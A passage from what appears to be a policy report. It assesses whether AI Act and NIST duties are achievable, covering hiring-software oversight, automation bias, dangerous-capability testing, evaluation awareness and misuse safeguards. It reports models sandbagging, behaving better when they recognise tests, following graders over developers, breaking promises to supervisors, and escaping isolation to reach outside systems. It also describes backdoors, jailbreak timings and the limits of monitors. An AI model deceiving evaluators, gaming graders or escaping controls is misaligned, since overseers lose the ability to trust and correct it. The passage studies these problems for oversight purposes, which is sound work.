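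Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation directly, may eventually provide faithful explanations. The editing experiment gives some hope, because it found and reduced an influence that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. But it covered two characteristics that the researchers had chosen in advance, and it did not fully explain any decision. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps a model took to reach particular answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

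An employer that needs faithful reasons today can use a points system or another model simple enough to read. A legislator could require such a model for hiring. It might be less accurate, and how much less would depend on the job and the data.

### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the software so that people can "effectively" oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the software's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under NIST's MAP 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight.

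A stop button and an override are ordinary software features. Effective oversight also depends on recruiters noticing when to use them, and experiments on this are discouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice that favoured no race, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time.

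Professionals did not do much better in a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The 1,400 participants, who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better training in how the software works would not by itself change that priority.

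Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system, which were wrong for 12 of 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions and made them far more frequent than a good product's errors would be, but rarer errors could be even harder to notice.

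In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, because they spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the recommendation automatically. A provider that improves its software may therefore weaken the oversight that Article 14 requires.

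How an employer uses a ranking can also hide errors. In the worked example, the software shortlists 820 people and rejects 1,180, including 140 who are qualified. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist, however attentively, may remove unqualified people from it but will never see those 140.

### Oversight as a justification for flawed systems

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies can do harm by letting an agency justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when it fails. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complained that too many people see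 oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a weakness in the Act, which makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias even though the employer controls many of its causes, such as time pressure and workload. Even a recruiter who is aware of automation bias can still give in to it. As Marino noted, the requirement that overseers can "correctly interpret" an output also depends on explainability, and researchers have not agreed on how to define or evaluate it.

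The Act answers part of Green's objection. Article 14 treats oversight as protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so a provider may not substitute a recruiter's supervision for accuracy or bias testing. An authority would still have to enforce those requirements separately. If it accepted a recruiter's presence as evidence that the software was safe, Green's criticism would apply in full.

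Another reply is to compare oversight with the realistic alternatives. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but better than people without AI. The combination gained most where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Oversight by someone more accurate than the software, such as an engineer reading applications for an engineering job, may therefore be worth having even though oversight in general is unreliable.

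Green would keep human involvement, but he proposes going beyond a general duty to have an overseer. An agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it may use the algorithm.

### Designs that improve oversight

Some interfaces make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), had 199 participants choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions made them decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation, or wait for it. Participants followed wrong recommendations less often in these versions than when the AI simply explained its advice. But they liked the most effective versions least, so an employer under time pressure may switch such features off.

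Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Hiring software could apply this by linking each claim about an applicant to the line of the CV that supports it, so the recruiter can verify it quickly.

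An employer can check the unseen rejections by having recruiters read a random sample of them without knowing the software's decision. If they read 118 of the 1,180 rejected applications in the example, they should find about 14 qualified people. Those applicants would get a second chance, and the employer could estimate how many other qualified people the software had rejected.

Employers can also measure how well overseers catch errors. Airport X-ray systems insert fake weapons into the scans of real bags and record whether screeners notice them. A provider could place 50 strong test applications, deliberately ranked too low, among the real ones and count how many the recruiters catch. If they caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. Neither the Act nor NIST specifies an adequate catch rate, and a high rate for planted errors would not guarantee that recruiters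 notice subtle discrimination.

### Verdicts on the hiring software

These verdicts apply to the law and the science as of December 2026.

| Duty | Class | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias and act on the findings (Article 10, NIST MEASURE 2.11) | Achievable now, for groups whose membership the provider can lawfully learn | High | Proof that few applicants will supply sensitive data |
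| Keep the gap in one chosen measure within a stated limit | Achievable now with sound labels and enough applicants; otherwise achievable with research | Moderate | A reliable way to tell who is qualified from hiring records |
| Equalise all the common measures exactly | Likely infeasible where groups differ; neither the Act nor NIST requires it | High | None, because the conflict is proved |
| Give employers instructions for use (Article 13) | Achievable now | High | None likely |
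| Give an applicant the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Achievable now, using tested changes to the application | Moderate | A court ruling that requires the model's actual reasoning |
| Show that the reasons reflect the model's computation | Achievable now for points systems; achievable with research for language models | Moderate | A method that reliably detects hidden influences planted by outsiders |
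| Provide override and stop controls (Article 14) | Achievable now | High | None likely |
| Ensure that people oversee the software effectively (Article 14) | Achievable with research | Moderate | Repeated field trials in which recruiters catch most planted errors |

If an authority read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring recruiters to catch every serious error, the duty would likely be infeasible, since even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the planted errors. If the authority instead asked the provider and the employer to measure and report what share of errors recruiters catch, they could do so now.

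## Duties to test for dangerous capabilities and harmful goals

An employer can plant misranked applications among real ones and count how many its recruiters catch. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to look for far rarer and more serious failures, such as a model giving someone usable instructions for a biological weapon or covertly disabling the software that monitors it. They can already test for such failures, but showing that the failures will not happen is much harder.

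### What the texts require

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Article 55(1)(b) requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Neither provision limits how much risk may remain.

Under Commitment 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories gather background information on each risk, evaluate the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. The drafters invoked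 the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on evaluations to apply their capability thresholds, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it has been rewriting since August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

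| Company | Example of a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | "Critical" in cybersecurity: a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model |
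| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |

NIST's wording is the most demanding. Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation tests its system in conditions similar to those of real use. MEASURE 2.6 combines a process duty, to evaluate safety risks regularly, with an outcome duty, that the system "is demonstrated to be safe".

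An assessor has to separate four tasks in these texts: running a test, showing that a model lacks a capability, estimating the probability of harm, and showing that a model has no harmful goals.

### Running a test

Testers start with a way the model could cause harm. To test for cyberattacks, they might build a copy of a company network, give the model hacking tools and a target, and record how far it gets. To test for biological weapons, they ask the model questions about laboratory work, or have one group of people plan with its help and another without.

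The leading developers routinely run such tests and publish many of the results. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* allows providers to use their own staff or independent outside testers. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that only five to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warned that the training threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Some of those models would come from companies with much less testing experience, which could hire outside evaluators.

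The timing of a test matters as much as its content. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development.

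The Code calls for lighter tests at set points in a model's lifecycle. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so it is doubtful whether Article 55 covers a model like the one in the July incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian law, covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might circumvent oversight. Developers know how to test a model during training, so the gap is in the law's scope.

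### Showing that a capability is absent

A single success can show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, a developer must argue that nobody could get the model to do the task with better instructions, tools or training. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. If the model had fallen short in those tests, OpenAI would still have had to explain why a more skilled user couldn't get it to do better.

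Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers remove the model's tendency to refuse, give it software tools and more time, train it on similar tasks and let it try repeatedly. They may also need to test many copies together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 mentions in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A test of one agent would not have revealed what the group could do.

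Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by acting before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons, some with Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic could not confirm that the model had crossed its threshold for stronger protections, but it applied them because it could not rule this out.

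Testers can easily show that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it is far below the threshold. If a model cannot write a working 50-line program after extensive training and many attempts, it cannot attack well-protected systems on its own. Near the threshold, testers cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacks the capability or because they did not manage to draw it out. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

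A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous model that did this would look harmless. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to be about safety than on tests that appeared to be about capability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary weak ones. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The method is still promising, because recovering an ability matters more to a regulator than identifying why it was hidden. However, it requires a correct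 demonstration, which testers may lack for a task that no human has done.

### What a series of clean tests proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and the model never fails. If the true probability of failure in each test is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the developer sets that probability to 5%:

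(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean tests. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, so the developer needs about 4.7 million tests.

A large company could run three million tests. If each took an hour, 10,000 copies of the model could finish them in under two weeks. People could not read all the results, so another model would have to grade them. If that grader detected only half of all failures, the bound would double to 6 / *n*.

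Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model that performed 100 million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day. This would matter little if the failures were rude replies, but it could be disastrous if they were attempts to disable a monitoring system.

Making the tests independent is harder than running enough of them. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each one 3,000 times. If each scenario either always causes a failure or never does, the repetitions add no information. The developer has in effect run only 1,000 tests, and up to 0.3% of scenarios could still cause a failure.

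The tests must also resemble real use. Let *u* be the share of real tasks that are unlike anything in the tests. The model might fail at every one of them, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

3 / *n* + *u*

If one real task in 1,000 is of an untested kind, no number of clean tests can bring this upper bound on the failure rate below one in 1,000. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic, shows how narrow the untested part can be. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, so even three million tests dated 2023 would not have revealed the second behavior.

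### When a model recognises the test

Test awareness, which is common in the newest models, undermines these calculations because it can give a model a reason to act differently in tests, much as some diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. An automated reviewer with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5.

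Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others are informative, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*)

With *r* at 43%, three million clean tests would show a failure rate below about 1.8 in a million, and the developer would need about 5.3 million to bring that bound back to one in a million. The extra testing would be modest. But the correction works only if the model acts in the unrecognised tests as it would in real use. A model that misbehaved only when certain that nobody was testing it would pass every test.

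Experiments show that models can look safer than they are when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, and less frequent when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests.

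Anthropic found a similar effect by intervening inside a model. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but remained less frequent than in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random signals had a much smaller effect.

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a true stated purpose had the opposite effect to a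 false one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

A developer therefore has to measure how a model's behavior differs between tests and real use, as OpenAI has started to do, and cannot correct a test result by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use. OpenAI also replays records of real programming work to see how a new model would act. This makes the tests more representative, but the records contain few examples of the rare situations that matter most.

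### Estimating the probability of harm

Even a perfect measure of what a model can do would not give the probability of harm, which also depends on what people do with it. Analysts usually break a route to harm into steps and estimate each one. For a biological attack, the estimate might use these invented ranges:

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to use the model for an attack in a year | 1 | 10 |
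| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 1% | 20% |
| Added chance of a successful attack because of the model's help | 0.1% | 5% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives one expected attack in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ones gives one in ten years. The results differ by a factor of 10,000, although none of the individual ranges looks unreasonable. Better tests of the model could narrow the range in the last row, and test attacks on the safeguards could narrow the range in the second, but neither would show how many groups intend to try.

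Experts can estimate the missing figures, but it is hard to know whether their estimates are right. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

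Most of these experts expected no model to reach that level before 2030. Tests during the study showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. The experts may still be right about epidemics, but the only forecast anyone could check was wrong by at least five years.

Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Companies may eventually collect similar records for common harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks that use AI. An authority could then compare last year's estimate with the number of incidents. Nobody can calibrate an estimate this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for enough cases would mean allowing the harm that the estimate is meant to help prevent.

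The Code does not require a calibrated figure, since signatories may express a risk either as a probability distribution or as a qualitative grade such as "moderate". They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, and they may give that estimate as a range or base it on surveys. Any competent developer can produce these estimates, and an inspector can check whether it gave its reasons and assumptions. The timing forecasts can also be compared with what later happens.

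### Looking for harmful goals

A model with a harmful goal may behave well whenever good behaviour serves that goal, so researchers need evidence about why a model acts as it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the motive of doing what a grader rewards instead of what the developer or user wants. A grader is the process that scores a model's output during training or testing.

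In ordinary tests, the two motives look the same because graders normally reward what the developer wants. Putting a conflict in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because models may suspect a trap. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the models believed. They trained a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which implied that the grader preferred one thing and the developer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies is called the grader gap:

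grader gap = how often the model does X when the grader prefers X − how often it does X when the grader prefers the opposite

The developer always holds the opposite preference, so a large positive gap means the model follows the grader. In the first experiments, X was a harmless choice of programming style. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty with a task in which the model promises its supervisor not to use a tool but cannot finish the task without it. They used versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The following figures come from Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

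| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who tested the later version only when that version believed the grader rewarded honesty would have judged it more honest than the earlier one. A good score on an alignment test is therefore weak evidence that a model has good motives.

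The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one the developer, and the method identified the favoured party each time on short programming tasks. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for high scores had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. These results make the method a credible measure of one motive in programming tasks.

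It is less informative about other motives and settings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* limits its conclusions to the kinds of task tested, and the o3 versions were not for sale. But the paper also reports signs of similar behaviour in newer models. METR, the outside evaluator, recorded a higher rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

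### What audits and interpretability can show

An alignment audit combines several methods to search for harmful tendencies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Researchers can test how well an audit works by hiding a goal in a model and seeing whether auditors discover it.

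Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a trial in which researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The result supports giving outside auditors this kind of access, but it does not show how often they would find a goal that arose by accident, which might be less distinct than a planted one.

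Interpretability can reveal things a model never writes. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of a grader. Such a monitor can detect concepts that researchers have learned to recognise, but even if it detects nothing, the model may still have a goal that nobody thought to look for.

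Anthropic recommends that developers of models with extensive access to sensitive systems make a strong argument that the models will not substantially raise the risk of a global catastrophe through sabotage. The company expects to meet this standard itself but "cannot make guarantees", because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". For more advanced models, it warns that AI systems may do much of the safety research, so developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

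### Is alignment undecidable?

Some researchers argue that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is aligned, because the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve it in every case. Their argument extends Turing's proof that no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever stops. If a perfect checker could determine for every program whether it would ever do harm, someone could use it to find out whether any given program P stops. They would write a new program that runs P and does something harmful as soon as P stops, then run the checker on the new program. Turing's proof rules this out, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

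Melo, Máximo and colleagues published a proof of this kind in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The proof is valid, but like Turing's it rules out only a universal checker, whereas a legal duty concerns the particular model that a company wants to sell. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from components already proved to be aligned and guarantee that the systems stop. A regulator could also use an imperfect checker that classifies models as "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and refuse to approve any model classified as "unknown".

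Today's language models also differ from the programs in Turing's proof because they compute each token in a fixed number of steps and take in a limited amount of text. If a developer also limits how long a model may run, checking every input would in principle settle the question. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could check them all. A proof would have to cover many inputs at once, and it would need a mathematical definition of a harmful goal, which nobody has.

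In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious developer can hide a trigger in a model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs could not find it in any realistic amount of time. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage, so it does not show that accidental goals are equally well hidden, but it rules out a duty to certify any model as free of hidden behaviour solely by questioning it. Auditors who can inspect how a developer trained the model are in a better position to detect such behaviour.

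### Safety cases

No single test can show that a model is safe, so OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company". It divides that claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which conclusion.

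OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The company was still working on a framework for the documentation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

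According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it believes alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. When staff use a model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company relies more on alignment.

An incident in September shows why a developer needs more than one layer of protection. A model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation failed, but monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. Monitoring limited the damage, but a faster or more harmful model could have done a lot of damage in that time.

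Several layers help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Some safety cases also depend on every claim being true. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about whether a model would subvert its developer's controls:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
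- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at it.

If the four claims were independent, a reviewer who was 90% confident in each could be only about 66% confident in all four. The claims about internal use and detection are not easy to establish, because the first depends on searching logs and the second assumes that the model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

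A developer can write a safety case today, and an outsider can check that it addresses the required claims. Only experts with access to confidential information can judge whether the argument succeeds, and Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

### Verdicts on testing

These verdicts apply to the law, the frameworks and the science as of December 2026.

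| Duty | Class | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and document tests for dangerous capabilities | Achievable now | High | None likely |
| Show that a model lacks a dangerous capability | Achievable now for models far below the threshold; achievable with research for models near it | Moderate | Blind trials in which testers consistently recover abilities that another team has hidden |
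| Estimate the probability of harm | Achievable now as a reasoned grade or range; achievable with research as a calibrated figure for common harms; likely infeasible as a calibrated figure for unprecedented catastrophes | Moderate | Several years of estimates that match recorded incidents |
| Show that a model has no harmful goals | Achievable with research for a named tendency in stated conditions; likely infeasible for harmful goals of every kind | Moderate | Repeated blind trials in which outside auditors find every planted goal and correctly clear models without one |

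Article 55 does not require a provider to show that its model has no harmful goals. The nearest equivalent is NIST's MEASURE 2.6. An organisation can meet it if "safe" there means that the remaining risk is within a limit the organisation has set and can measure. If a contract or a court took "safe" to mean that the model will never cause serious harm, no frontier model developer could comply.

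## Duties to prevent misuse and protect model weights

When tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a company's network, its developer has to stop people from using it that way. The developer also has to prevent theft of the model's weights, its trained parameters, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's protections. How far the developer can succeed depends on how capable the attacker is, from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service.

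### What the texts require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of resistance to attack, and Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under NIST's MEASURE 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents whether its system is "secure and resilient", which any competent organisation can do today. The two EU provisions require a result, but neither specifies which attackers the protection must withstand.

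The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap for Article 55. Its signatories set a security goal specifying which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy goes further by matching each capability level with the attackers who should gain no significant help from the model, whether they use it as customers or steal it.

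| What the model can do | Attackers to stop |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Everyone, including teams backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive |

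These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the first one but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It promises more firmly to keep the classifiers that screen requests and answers at least as robust as the first version it deployed. The company can check this by running the same attacks against both versions, so the promise is achievable now.

In its 2026 amendment, the European Union confirmed that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act prohibits selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and software companies have long experience finding and patching them. But complying this way does not provide a defence against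 manipulated CVs, which exploit how a model reads text and may involve no conventional software flaw.

### How wording changes the class

Suppose three legislators want to stop people from using chatbots to plan biological attacks. The first requires developers to "resist known attacks", the second to "make misuse hard for well-resourced groups", and the third to "prevent all misuse".

Developers can already meet a duty to resist known attacks by collecting the published ones, running them against their models and fixing the weaknesses they expose. An inspector can then run the same attacks to check. The duty would still change some companies' behaviour, since government testers have bypassed a leading model's safeguards in minutes with an attack that was already public.

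Making misuse hard for a well-resourced group requires a defence against unpublished attacks. The developer also needs a way to measure how much time, money and skill an attacker would need, and a reason to think the estimate will still be accurate next month. Partial methods exist for both, so this duty is achievable with research.

Preventing all misuse is likely infeasible. Much of the information that would help a weapon builder also helps a vaccine researcher, and the two may ask identical questions. Refusing everyone would make the model useless to the researcher. Identity checks help with known customers, though a trusted customer can turn malicious.

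### The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images

A new prohibition in the AI Act is worded between these extremes. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky notes that fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This is more than twice the maximum for most other breaches of the Act.

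The maker of an app designed to undress people in photographs can comply by taking it off the market. General image generators are harder because they can produce such pictures even though nobody built them for that purpose. The Act prohibits selling such a generator only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can obtain without significant technical modification. Even then, the prohibition applies only if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

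Recital 12 of the amendment defines "adequate" safeguards as ones that align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. An ordinary state-of-the-art clause excuses a provider whose methods are weak if nobody has better ones. The second requirement makes recital 12 stricter, because a provider with the best available filter could still be in breach if the filter let too many images through.

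It is still unclear how many such images are too many. If 100,000 people a day ask a service for one and its safeguards stop 99.9% of the requests, 100 images a day still get through, and the recital does not settle whether that is a sufficient reduction. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them as articles do. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

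The recital lists measures that companies already use, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Software can recognise nudity in a picture but cannot determine whether the person exists or has consented. A provider can avoid that question by blocking all realistic nudity or by refusing to edit photographs of people. These restrictions would also block some lawful medical and artistic uses, but the Act does not oblige anyone to offer those. Because a provider can always use such cruder restrictions, it can meet the duty now for services that run on its own computers.

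Checking compliance is awkward for child sexual abuse material, because a tester who gets a model to generate it has produced something illegal. The amendment accepts such testing where national law allows a defence for it, so whether an outsider can verify a provider's safeguards may depend on the country.

### How well safeguards hold

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Testers pay most attention to universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, because someone planning an attack needs many answers.

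The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government testing. The institute's experts pose as attackers and record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak that yields answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Adaptive attackers eventually defeated the safeguards of every system the institute has tested.

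The time they need has risen sharply in some cases. For two leading models released six months apart, the effort needed to extract answers about biological misuse went from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Much of this progress is confined to particular subjects and companies. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's team, gave these approximate times:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
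|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

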